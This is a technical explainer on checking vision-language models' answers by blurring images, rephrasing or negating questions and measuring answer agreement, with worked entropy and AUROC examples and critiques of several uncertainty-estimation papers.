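# Checking a vision-language model's answer by changing the image or the question

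## Why ask again with a changed input

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a piece of text and produces text. A user can show it a photograph and ask what the man is holding, or show it a medical scan and ask what is wrong. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) lists diagnosis, robotics and autonomous driving among the uses, and a wrong answer in any of these can hurt someone. Wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, so it would help to have a number with each answer that estimates how likely it is to be right.

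One way to estimate the reliability of a model's answer is to ask again. The model first answers the unchanged image and question, which gives the original answer, the one being checked. It then answers several more times, usually with the image or question changed, and a program measures how far the answers agree. This requires no answer key and, in its simplest form, no access to the model's internals.

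Most papers describe the errors they target as hallucinations. Strictly, a hallucination is an answer or claim that the image does not support, such as a dog in the description of an empty street. Researchers use the term more loosely in experiments. Zhang and colleagues compare each original answer with the benchmark's answer key and count every mismatch as a hallucination. Two of their four benchmarks consist of school and college questions, where a model can read the picture correctly and still get the physics wrong.

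### Sampling the same input

A VLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same answer each time. Random decoding draws a token according to the probabilities, adjusted by a setting called the temperature. Near zero, the most probable token is nearly always drawn, and higher temperatures make the other tokens more likely. Output sampling uses random decoding to draw several answers to an unchanged input. The hope is that the answers will agree when the model has a firm answer and vary when it is guessing.

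Sampled answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, and a measure of scatter has to allow for this. A model that alternates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain about the capital. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore groups the sampled answers into semantic clusters, sets of answers that mean the same thing, and measures the spread over clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context is needed because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and implies nothing. A small language model trained to recognise implication judges whether two answers match. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

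The measure of spread is entropy. If cluster *k* has probability *p*ₖ, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. With the two Paris answers in one cluster the entropy drops to 0.33, which is a fairer picture of how much doubt there is.

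Those probabilities come from inside the model, and some commercial systems do not reveal them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore add a discrete version, which uses the share of the sampled answers that falls in each cluster. They found that it works about as well. Suppose a model answers a question about an object in a photograph ten times, with "pouch" six times, "bag" three times and "pocket" once. A pouch is a kind of bag but a bag need not be a pouch, so the two-way test keeps them apart, and the discrete semantic entropy is

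−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten identical answers give 0. Ten answers that all differ in meaning give ln 10, or 2.30, the most that ten samples can produce.

For text-only models, this spread tracks errors fairly well. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from a model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the ten answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The clustering step can also separate answers that agree. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others. The program put the year and the full date in separate clusters and scored a correct answer as doubtful.

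### The wrong answer that never varies

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) open *Visual Semantic Entropy* with an ambiguous image for which repeated sampling gave only "pouch", although the correct answer was "bag". Because the samples all agree, the entropy is 0, the best possible score, even though the answer is wrong. After the researchers altered the image slightly, the samples included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". They attribute the original agreement to overconfident internal representations of the image, which leave little room for random decoding to vary the answer.

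Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one draw and KRAS G12D (incorrect) on the next. An error that a model has learned from its training data, such as a popular misconception, recurs on every draw, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help there.

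If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, ten draws will all return that answer about 90% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, they will do so about 35% of the time. Raising the temperature makes the draws more varied, but it also does this on questions the model would have got right. Kuhn and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave more varied and less accurate answers, and that semantic entropy worked best on their trivia questions at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues show a VLM that kept giving similar wrong answers even at a raised temperature.

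Random decoding samples repeatedly from the probability distribution that the model computes for one exact image and wording. Changing the image or the wording makes the model compute a new distribution. If the answer "pouch" depended on a shadow near the clasp or on one word in the question, a slightly different input may change the answer to "bag", and this disagreement can appear even with greedy decoding.

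Most methods change the input and sample randomly at the same time. Huy and colleagues decode the original answer greedily, then draw ten more at a temperature of 1.0, each from a separately noised copy of the image. Zhang and colleagues draw five answers, also at a raised temperature, each from a blurred image with a reworded question. The resulting spread therefore combines variation from both sources. By a standard identity in information theory, the entropy of the pooled answers equals the average entropy within each version of the input plus the mutual information between version and answer, which is how much one learns about the answer from knowing which version produced it.

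The split of six, three and one can arise in different ways. The model might have varied its answers like that on the original image, in which case the changes contributed nothing. Or it might always answer "pouch" on six of the copies, "bag" on three and "pocket" on one, which would mean the changes caused all the variation. Both cases score 0.90, and a single answer per version isn't enough to tell them apart. Showing that the changed input helped requires a control with the same number of samples, at the same temperature, on the original input.

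### What a reliable answer should do

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the image or the question before the model answers again. The meaning of the new answer depends on how the change affects the correct answer.

An answer-preserving perturbation changes the input but leaves the correct answer the same and still possible to find. For example, "What is the man holding?" can be reworded as "Which object is in the man's hand?", and a light blur usually preserves the answer too. A reliable answer should not change under such a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a short-sighted person taking off their glasses. If the person perceives an object the same way with and without them, they are probably sure of it. Zhang and colleagues insist on keeping the meaning fixed because a different answer may be reasonable once the meaning has shifted, and counting it as doubt inflates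 the uncertainty score.

That objection only holds if nobody knows how the answer should change. An answer-changing perturbation makes a different answer correct, so one can check whether the model's answer changes too. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, as when a model says yes both to "Is the door open?" and to "Is the door closed?"

Evidence-removing perturbations hide or destroy the part of the image needed to answer. For example, we can black out the man's hands and ask again what he is holding. A model that relied on them should now decline to answer, or at least become less confident. If it still answers "umbrella" and its probability hasn't dropped, the original answer probably depended little on what was in his hands. It may still have depended on something else in the picture, such as rain, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that the model ignored the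 image.

Answer-preserving and answer-changing tests catch different errors. A model that answers "yellow" to every question about a banana's colour, whatever the photograph shows, will give the same answer after blur, noise or rewording, even if the banana is green. Recolouring the banana or covering it up would expose the problem. The large practical advantage of answer-preserving changes is that a program can apply them without being given the correct answer. For an answer-changing test, someone has to work out the new answer.

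The category an edit belongs to can also depend on the question. Mirroring a photograph makes no difference to "What animal is this?", reverses the answer to "Which side is the cat on?" and may make a street sign illegible. A light blur is harmless when the question is about colour but can make a question about small print unanswerable. Zhang and colleagues class all blurring as meaning-preserving and all flipping as meaning-altering. This is convenient in an experiment, but it is wrong for questions where blurring hides the answer or flipping leaves it unchanged.

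### Test-time augmentation

The idea is older than VLMs. People who train image classifiers have long added flipped, cropped and rotated copies of images to their training sets, which is called data augmentation. Test-time augmentation makes such copies of the image being classified and combines the predictions for them. Researchers first used it to improve accuracy, but Ayhan and Berens (2018) used it to measure uncertainty in diagnosing diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. According to a systematic review, *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, they applied 128 augmentations, from crops to colour changes, and took the interquartile range of the predictions as the uncertainty. When the uncertain cases went to a medical expert, the classifier's results on the remaining cases improved.

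Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave the practice a theory. They treat a scan as one of many that the machine could have produced of the same patient:

*X* = *T*(*X*₀) + *e*

Here *X*₀ is an underlying image in some fixed position, *T* is a random flip, rotation or change of scale, *e* is noise, and *X* is the scan on the screen. A prediction from *X* alone depends partly on the particular values of *T* and *e*. The method therefore draws many pairs of values for *T* and *e*, reverses the effect of each pair on *X* to get a candidate for *X*₀, runs the network on every candidate, and computes −Σ *p*ₘ ln *p*ₘ, where *p*ₘ is the share of runs that gave label *m*. Discrete semantic entropy, introduced six years later, uses the same formula. No clustering step is needed here, because a classifier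 picks from a fixed list of labels, so the same answer never appears in two wordings.

They tested augmentation on outlining the fetal brain in MRI slices, with 20 runs per slice, and compared it with test-time dropout, which leaves the scan unchanged and switches off a random part of the network on each run. In the examples they show, dropout gave high uncertainty mainly along the border of the outline and low uncertainty across whole regions that the network had got wrong. Augmentation gave high uncertainty in most of those regions, and it also led to fewer confident errors over the test set.

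This looks much like the case of the pouch, where randomness inside the model missed mistakes that altered inputs revealed. The parallel is loose, though, because that network had trained on flips and rotations drawn from the same distributions as those used in testing, whereas a VLM's developers may never have prepared it for the noise or blur that a tester applies. Wang and colleagues also knew exactly how the answer should change. An outline should turn with the image, so they rotated each prediction back before comparing it with the others. Testers seldom know how the answer to a free-form question about a photograph should change.

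Papers disagree about which kind of uncertainty the spread measures. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Wang and colleagues classify the variation across altered copies as aleatoric. Huy and colleagues use a very similar method, adding noise to an image, but call it a probe of epistemic uncertainty. The calculation does not depend on the label. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can usefully test whether high scores go with wrong answers.

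### Measuring whether the scores work

In an example with five questions, the model gets three right, with uncertainty scores of 0.0, 0.3 and 0.9, and two wrong, with scores of 0.5 and 1.3.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one here. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, and in the sixth it scores 0.5 while the right answer scores 0.9. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (Kuhn and colleagues print the definition with right and wrong swapped, evidently by mistake.) Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of text model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

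Detection accuracy is the share of answers correctly classified as right or wrong, where an answer is classified as wrong if it scores above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 1 throughout. In the example, this threshold flags only the answer that scores 1.3 and misses the wrong answer that scores 0.5, so four of the five classifications are correct, or 80%. It also would not flag the mixture of "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", which scores 0.90 nats.

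Coverage at 20% risk is closer to what a user cares about. It is the largest share of questions a system can answer, starting with the least uncertain, while getting at most 20% of those answers wrong. The two most certain of the five answers are right. Adding the third raises the error rate to one in three, and adding the rest never brings it back down to 20%, so the coverage is two out of five, or 40%. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar measure, rejection accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right when the system answers a fixed share of the questions.

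Now suppose the test is harder, with three copies of each question the model got wrong. The model gets six of the nine questions wrong, and every score is the same as before.

| | 5 questions, 2 wrong | 9 questions, 6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Detection accuracy, threshold 1 | 80% | 67% |
| Detection accuracy if every answer is flagged | 40% | 67% |
| Coverage at 20% risk | 40% | 22% |

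AUROC stays the same because it compares the scores of wrong answers with those of right ones, regardless of how many there are of each. In practice, a harder test may also shift the scores themselves, and then AUROC will change too. Detection accuracy falls by 13 points even though the method is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the harder test it does no better than a program that flags every answer. Coverage also falls, as it should, because a system that is wrong more often can safely give fewer answers.

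The highest detection accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report is 92.02%, for the model InternVL2-26B on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. If that model answers 92% of the questions correctly, a program that never flags an answer would also be 92% accurate.

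## Rephrased and negated questions

Any competent language model can reword the question, and the image stays unchanged. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) made an early case for using rewording to check black-box VLMs, which a customer can query but not inspect. They considered systems that may decline to answer a question.

The simplest way to decide which questions a model should decline is by its confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer. Khan and Fu first tried this on BLIP, a VLM with about 200 million parameters. It worked well on VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs of the kind BLIP had trained on. After they discarded the least confident 40% of the answers, nearly all the rest were right. It worked less well on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool such models. After they discarded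 the least confident half of the answers on each set, about 40% of the rest were still wrong. On AdVQA, only 69% of the most confident tenth were right.

### Agreement over rephrasings

In their alternative, a second, much smaller model receives the image and the black-box model's original answer, and writes a question that the answer would fit. The black-box model then answers the new question about the same image. After five rounds, the score is the share of new answers that match the original. If the original question was "What are those two reaching for?" and the answer was "frisbee", the smaller model might write "what is the guy catching?". If four of the five new answers were "frisbee", the score would be 0.8.

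The generator never receives the original question. Khan and Fu trained it on VQAv2 to produce the question from the image and the right answer. The models under test chose the highest-scoring entry from a fixed list of common answers, so a program could compare answers word for word without clustering. Because this method involved no random decoding, all the disagreement came from the change of question.

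BLIP's error rate was lower among answers that stayed the same across all five rephrasings. Khan and Fu report how many questions the model can answer at fixed error rates, so some of these figures are ranges.

| Dataset | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, all five rephrasings agree |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 16% | 8–9% |
| OK-VQA | 52% | 40–45% |
| AdVQA | 57% | 50–55% |

The error rate roughly halved on the familiar questions but fell much less on the two hard sets, where BLIP's confidence was also least useful. On AdVQA, requiring all five to agree reduced the share of the remaining questions that BLIP could answer at 30% risk, from 9% to 4%.

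Khan and Fu also report higher coverage for consistent answers, but only as a share of the questions that passed the consistency filter. On OK-VQA, BLIP's coverage at 20% risk rises from 25% for all questions to 44% for those with five agreeing rephrasings. (For ALBEF, another model of BLIP's size, it rises from 21% to 47%.) Only about 40% of OK-VQA questions passed the filter, so the 44% amounts to roughly 18% of the whole dataset, which is less than the 25% that BLIP's confidence achieves without rephrasing. Users without access to the confidence scores can't get the risk down to 20% with any cut-off on consistency alone, because even the fully consistent answers on OK-VQA are wrong more than 40% of the time.

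Consistency carries some information that confidence lacks, since many low-confidence answers were stable under rephrasing and some high-confidence ones were not. A score that combined the two might work better than either alone, but using one as a filter for the other discards too many good answers. The model that generates the rephrasings can be small. Rephrasings from one with 200 million parameters were still enough to identify the riskier answers of BLIP-2, which is built around a language model with 11 billion.

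### How faithful the rephrasings were

Some of the generated questions keep the meaning of the original. "What make is the bike?" became "what brand of motorcycle?", and a question about the number of roses in a vase became "how many flowers are in the vase?". Others are not rephrasings. For a question about what food some people were eating, with the answer "big sandwich", one of the five new questions was "why are the people hungry?". For a question about the name of an object, a pair of scissors, a new question was about what the scissors were being used for. Sensible answers to these two new questions would not match the model's correct answers to the originals.

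Khan and Fu call these pseudo-rephrasings. They argue that a new question can differ in meaning from the original as long as it has the same answer, and that their questions were good enough because consistency still tracked accuracy. But the questions about hunger and scissors differ from the originals in both meaning and answer.

There may be another reason why the method works with such questions. The generator writes a question to fit whatever answer it is given, even a wrong one. When Khan and Fu gave it a photograph of surfing and the answer "turtle", one of its questions was "what kind of animal is the man holding in his hand?". A model that answers from the photograph is unlikely to answer "turtle" to that question. The score would then partly measure whether the answer fits the image, which is useful, but the method is supposed to measure sensitivity to wording. A leading question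 could also make a model repeat its mistake.

### When the wording changes the right answer

Even a careful rephrasing can shift the emphasis of a question. If a photograph shows a man with an umbrella in his hand and a rucksack on his back, the answer to "What is the man holding?" is "umbrella". A language model asked for variations might offer "What is the man carrying?", to which "rucksack" is at least as good an answer. If three out of five versions produce "umbrella" and two produce "rucksack", the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats and the agreement is 60%. These scores make the original answer look doubtful, even though the vision-language model has recognised both objects and answered every question correctly.

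Altering the image slightly while keeping each wording fixed can separate the two explanations. If the question with "holding" gets "umbrella" every time and the one with "carrying" gets "rucksack" every time, the disagreement comes from the words. If both wordings get a mixture of answers, the model is probably unsure what is in the picture.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses 92,856 paraphrases to measure how the wording of questions about chest X-rays affects models' answers. It includes a paraphrase only if a language model judged that it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. With random decoding switched off, models changed their answers at rates from 3% to 37%. For example, a model might say no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" but yes to a question about a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. Synonym swaps like this had the smallest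 effect, changing 6–8% of answers.

The largest effect, 25–35%, came from changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?". These passed the filter, and a second language model agreed with the first on 91.6% of a sample of 500 pairs. Still, a radiologist who notices a faint line might well say that there is a sign of a collapsed lung but not that the lung has collapsed. Sadanandan and Behzadan make a similar point about an ambiguous shadow, where "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" may have different correct answers.

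Some of the changed answers were associated with poor use of the image. In 200 X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the abnormality, the model put 41% less of its attention (the internal weight it gives to each part of the input) on the outlined area when its answer changed than when it didn't. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model relies on, as the researchers acknowledge, but this is some evidence that answers that change with the wording can indicate uncertainty about the image.

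Consistent answers can also be misleading. On questions about whether a finding was present, the medical model MedGemma-27B changed its answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one, so some of its consistency probably came from relying little on the X-ray. According to Huy and colleagues, wording often accounts for most of the variation when a method changes the image and question together.

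### Divergence and conflict

If three answers were "the door is open" and two were "the door is closed", the entropy would be the same as for the umbrella and the rucksack, although here at least two answers must be wrong. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on their meanings.

Shi, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Inconsistency Is Equal*, base their method on this objection. They argue that entropy mostly reflects the number of clusters, so it can be higher for harmless variety than for contradiction. In their opening example, varied but compatible answers score 1.522 and contradictory ones score 0.971. Those are the entropies, in bits, of five answers split two, two and one, and of five split three and two.

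Their method perturbs the inputs by pairing ten paraphrases with ten strengths of blur. It uses a temperature of only 0.1, so random decoding should contribute little to the variation in answers. The new part is the scoring, which borrows from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted.

The program first groups equivalent answers into clusters with the usual two-way implication test. An embedding model then converts each answer to a list of numbers, arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and a small neural network adjusts the numbers to take account of the clusters. For each answer, the program works out its average similarity to the members of every cluster and scales the results to add up to 1. Call the share for cluster *k* *p*ₖ. With *K* clusters, the uncommitted part of the answer's belief is

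*m*(Θ) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ / log₂ *K*

and the rest goes to the clusters in proportion to their shares:

*m*(*C*ₖ) = (1 − *m*(Θ)) *p*ₖ.

An answer that resembles only its own cluster commits nearly all its belief there, and one that resembles every cluster equally commits none.

Belief divergence measures how far apart the clusters are. The program averages the beliefs within each cluster and adds up the distances between these averages, so the total still tends to grow with the number of clusters, which Shi and colleagues intended. Belief conflict compares answers *i* and *j* from different clusters:

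κ = Σ *m*ᵢ(*C*ₖ) *m*ⱼ(*C*ₗ), summed over all *k* ≠ *l*.

κ is large when the two answers commit strongly to different clusters. The program averages κ over pairs of answers and then over pairs of clusters. It converts both results to consistency scores between 0 and 1, using exp(−*x*), and averages the two scores.

No step of this calculation tests whether two answers contradict each other. If there are two clusters, and each answer has a share of 0.9 in its own cluster and 0.1 in the other, the conflict between answers from different clusters is 0.23. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, it drops to 0.0004. Conflict is therefore high when the answers are dissimilar, but embedding models often place opposites such as "the door is open" and "the door is closed" close together, because they share most of their words and contexts. Unless the adjustment step separates such a pair, the calculated conflict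 will be almost zero. A language model that can recognise implication can usually recognise contradiction too, so the method could have tested for contradiction directly.

Shi and colleagues show a constructed case in which their score behaves as intended. The score is worse for "cut apple" against "wash banana" than for "cut apple" against "process fruit", while every rival method they tried ranks the two pairs the other way. But apples and bananas are also less alike than apples and fruit, so similarity alone could explain the result.

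Their benchmark results allow a comparison with simply counting clusters. The results are averages over the 13 VLMs they tested on MM-Vet-V2, a general benchmark, and VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans.

| AUROC, average of 13 models | MM-Vet-V2 | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 0.649 | 0.617 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.682 | 0.642 |
| Divergence and conflict combined | 0.694 | 0.652 |

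Entropy does better than a bare count of clusters, so cluster sizes matter, and the claim that entropy mostly counts clusters is somewhat overstated. The new score improves on entropy by only about 0.01. Divergence alone often beat conflict alone, and Shi and colleagues suggest that their blurring and paraphrasing mainly produces ambiguity. That fits the umbrella example, where rewording the question brought out a second true answer. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes a related split between conflict and ignorance, but calculates it from the model's internals, so the method can't be used on most commercial systems.

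### A statement and its negation

Yes-or-no questions allow a more direct check for contradictions. If a model accepts "There is a cat in the image", it should reject "There is no cat in the image". Researchers had used such tests on earlier question-answering systems. *VQA-LOL* (2020) found that inserting "not" into a question could produce wrong answers. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (2023) turned questions and their answers into statements and counted two statements as inconsistent if they could not both be true.

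*UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) uses negation to estimate whether an individual answer is right. UHP stands for "unique hallucination pattern", where a hallucination is any wrong answer. A small language model, Phi-2, converts the question into a statement and its negation. The VLM judges each as true or false under changes to either the image or the wording, which gives four groups of judgements.

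| | Statement | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Image changes, wording fixed | "There is a cat in the image", with 10 altered images | "There is no cat in the image", with 10 altered images |
| Wording changes, image fixed | 4 paraphrases of the statement | 4 paraphrases of the negation |

For each group, the program calculates the share of judgements that agree with the original answer. If that answer was yes, agreement means judging the statement true and the negation false. The program also calculates the share of pairs within each group that match each other, and the absolute difference in agreement between every two groups. Four groups give eight shares and six differences, or 14 numbers in total.

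A model that answers "true" to everything says yes to the original question and accepts every version of the statement, so a test that used only rephrasing or image changes would show perfect agreement. Negated statements reveal the contradiction because the model accepts those too. Its agreement with the original answer is then 1 for both statement groups and 0 for both negation groups. Ezzati and colleagues found something close to this in InstructBLIP, one of their three VLMs, whose errors were concentrated where it accepted both the paraphrased statements and the paraphrased negations.

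A small classifier takes the 14 numbers and estimates whether the original answer was wrong. It has to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Ezzati and colleagues tried eight kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to boosted decision trees, and kept whichever did best in validation. For each benchmark, they sampled 2,000 questions, using 1,600 to train and choose the classifier and 400 to test it. Khan and Fu's score doesn't require the model's answers to be marked. Their question generator was trained on VQAv2's labelled questions, but it can be used with a new VLM immediately.

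All 14 numbers can be calculated from four, the share of judgements in each group that agree with the original answer. If eight of ten judgements agree, for example, we can work out how many pairs match, and the differences between groups are simple subtraction. Adding the differences therefore provided no new information, yet it raised InstructBLIP's AUROC on one benchmark from 0.62 to 0.78. This suggests that the results depend a good deal on which classifier was fitted and how well it learned from 1,600 examples.

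The benchmarks were AMBER and PhD, which both use yes-or-no questions about what an image shows. PhD is harder and includes images that contradict common sense. The competing methods had the same choice of classifiers. White-box methods use the model's internal signals, such as its probabilities.

| AUROC | UHP Detection | Best black-box rival | Best white-box rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, InstructBLIP-7B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
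| AMBER, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| AMBER, InternVL-4B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| PhD, InstructBLIP-7B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| PhD, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| PhD, InternVL-4B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

UHP Detection performs best in five of the six cases, by a clear margin on AMBER and a smaller one on PhD. Ezzati and colleagues report a gain of up to 13 points on PhD, but that is over a weaker competing method on Qwen2.5-VL. The gain over the best competing black-box method on the same model is about 8 points.

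The full version of UHP Detection queries the VLM 30 times per question, while most of the other methods query it 10 times. Ezzati and colleagues therefore include a comparison using the same number of queries, but it compares the other methods' scores on PhD with their own method's scores on AMBER. When all the scores come from AMBER, a 10-query version of UHP Detection still scores higher on Qwen2.5-VL, 0.82 to 0.76, but the margin is about half the one they report.

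Negation accounts for part of the advantage. Removing the two negation groups lowered AUROC on AMBER by 6 points for InstructBLIP, 11 for Qwen2.5-VL and 3 for InternVL, although it also halved the number of judgements. Changing only the text, with both statements and negations, gave AUROCs of 0.68, 0.82 and 0.76 respectively, which for Qwen2.5-VL was nearly as good as the full method.

### What a failed negation test means

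A model can fail a negated-question test because it handles the word "not" badly. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) changed questions such as "Who wrote this book?" to "Who did not write this book?" and gave 20 VLMs two answers to choose from. Accuracy was on average 29.7 points lower than on the original questions. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, dropped from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions. The researchers suggest that training data partly explains the drop, since only 1.1% of the conversations used to tune one typical VLM contain the word "not". The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

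A model that ignores negation will accept both "There is a cat" and "There is no cat" when shown an obvious cat. Its original answer is right, and the contradiction reveals a problem with how it handles language. A bias towards agreeing has a similar effect. *VaPR* (2025) reports that the standard versions of LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" even on questions where the answer was "no". If a model always says "true", the four agreement shares are the same whether or not there is a cat, so no classifier could use them to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

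This is a good reason to train on labelled answers. A fixed rule would have to assume that a contradiction means an error, whereas a classifier can learn how often that holds for a particular model. But what it learns may not carry over to other questions. For Qwen2.5-VL on PhD, AUROC was 0.79 when the classifier was trained on PhD and 0.68 when it was trained on AMBER, below the 0.74 of the best competing white-box method. The loss was smaller on AMBER, where training on PhD instead lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.81.

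UHP Detection also works only on yes-or-no questions. Ezzati and colleagues suggest extending it to longer text by treating each generated sentence as the statement and writing its negation, but they lack a reliable automatic way to label the sentences for training. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) uses a simpler method, turning the claims in a caption into short questions. A model may mention a potted plant in its description of a room and then answer "no" when asked whether the image contains one.

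## Blurred images paired with rephrased questions

Unlike UHP Detection, VL-Uncertainty is not limited to yes-or-no questions and needs no training. Zhang and colleagues released it in November 2024 and reported that it clearly outperformed repeated sampling of the unchanged input. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, later found that the two methods performed equally well on average. The way Zhang and colleagues scored their experiments may explain much of the difference between these findings.

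### The procedure

1. The VLM gives its original answer at a temperature of 0.1.
2. A program makes five copies of the image with Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The radius, which sets how far the averaging reaches, rises from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2.
3. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rewrites the question five times, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Its instructions are to change the wording, structure, grammar or narrative but keep the meaning.
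4. The program pairs the weakest blur with the lowest-temperature rewording, the next weakest with the next lowest, and so on.
5. The VLM answers each of the five pairs, at a higher temperature than in step 1.
6. A Qwen2.5 model sorts the new answers into semantic clusters with the two-way implication test.
7. The program calculates the entropy of the clusters. If it is above 1, the program flags the original answer as wrong.

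The entropy depends only on the five new answers. Suppose the VLM's first answer is that a man is holding an umbrella, but its answer for all five changed versions is "rucksack". The entropy is 0, so the program accepts "umbrella" as reliable. Khan and Fu's score, which counts matches with the original answer, would be at its lowest in the same case.

Step 4 uses temperature to measure how much the language model has changed the question, just as the width of the blur measures how much the image has changed. A wider blur always removes more detail, but a higher temperature only makes the choice of words more random. The model is also told to reword the question at every temperature, so the version at 0.5 may well be closer to the original than the one at 0.1.

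In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the question is why a woman has both hands in the air. The VLM answers that she is celebrating, but the benchmark's answer is that she has just shot a basketball. Five answers sampled on the unchanged input still say she is celebrating, and their entropy is 0.72. With blurred images and rephrased questions, the answers include "Basketball", "She could be playing basketball" and a remark about looking stylish at a "hoop game event". The entropy rises to 1.92, and the program correctly flags the original answer. But most of the new answers connect the scene to basketball and are put in different clusters because they differ in detail, so part of the high entropy doesn't reflect doubt about what is in the picture.

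### What a threshold of 1 flags

Five answers can split into clusters in seven ways. Whether the program flags a split depends on the base of the logarithm in the entropy formula.

| Sizes of clusters | Entropy in nats (natural log) | Entropy in bits (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
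| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 2.32 |

With natural logarithms, the program flags five answers split two, two and one, but not three, one and one. With base 2, it flags both. Zhang and colleagues write only "log" in their formula, but the experiments almost certainly used base 2. The two scores in the basketball example, 0.72 and 1.92, appear only in the bits column, and the axis of their histogram of scores runs to 2.5, although five answers cannot exceed 1.61 nats. With base 2, the program would flag the mixture of "pouch", "bag" and "pocket" from the ambiguous photograph, because its score is 1.30 bits, above the threshold, rather than 0.90 nats, below it.

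With entropy measured in base 2, the program flags an original answer exactly when the five new answers have three or more different meanings. Two meanings give at most 1 bit of entropy, and three or more give at least 1.37 bits, so counting the meanings would produce the same flags.

This rule can't flag the answer to a yes-or-no question if the model answers only yes or no. Zhang and colleagues introduce their method with a figure in which it catches a wrong answer about whether a man is the current American president. The new answers in the figure are a mixture of yes and no, so the program would not flag the wrong answer at a threshold of 1 with either logarithm base.

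The same goes for multiple-choice questions with two options. Seifi and colleagues report that ScienceQA questions have two to four options. They drew ten answers per question from the unchanged input at a temperature of 1.0, and on multiple-choice questions the answers fell into 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average, so five answers will seldom have the three meanings that a flag requires.

### Results on ten models

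Zhang and colleagues tested ten VLMs from four families (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2), with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks with open-ended questions about images, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, and two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMMU and ScienceQA. They mainly compared their method with semantic entropy calculated from samples on the unchanged input, using the same threshold of 1. The accuracies below are averages over the ten models.

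| Benchmark | Questions | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 218 | 65.3% | 71.8% | 0.9 to 11.0 points |
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | 62.3% | 72.0% | 3.3 to 20.0 points |
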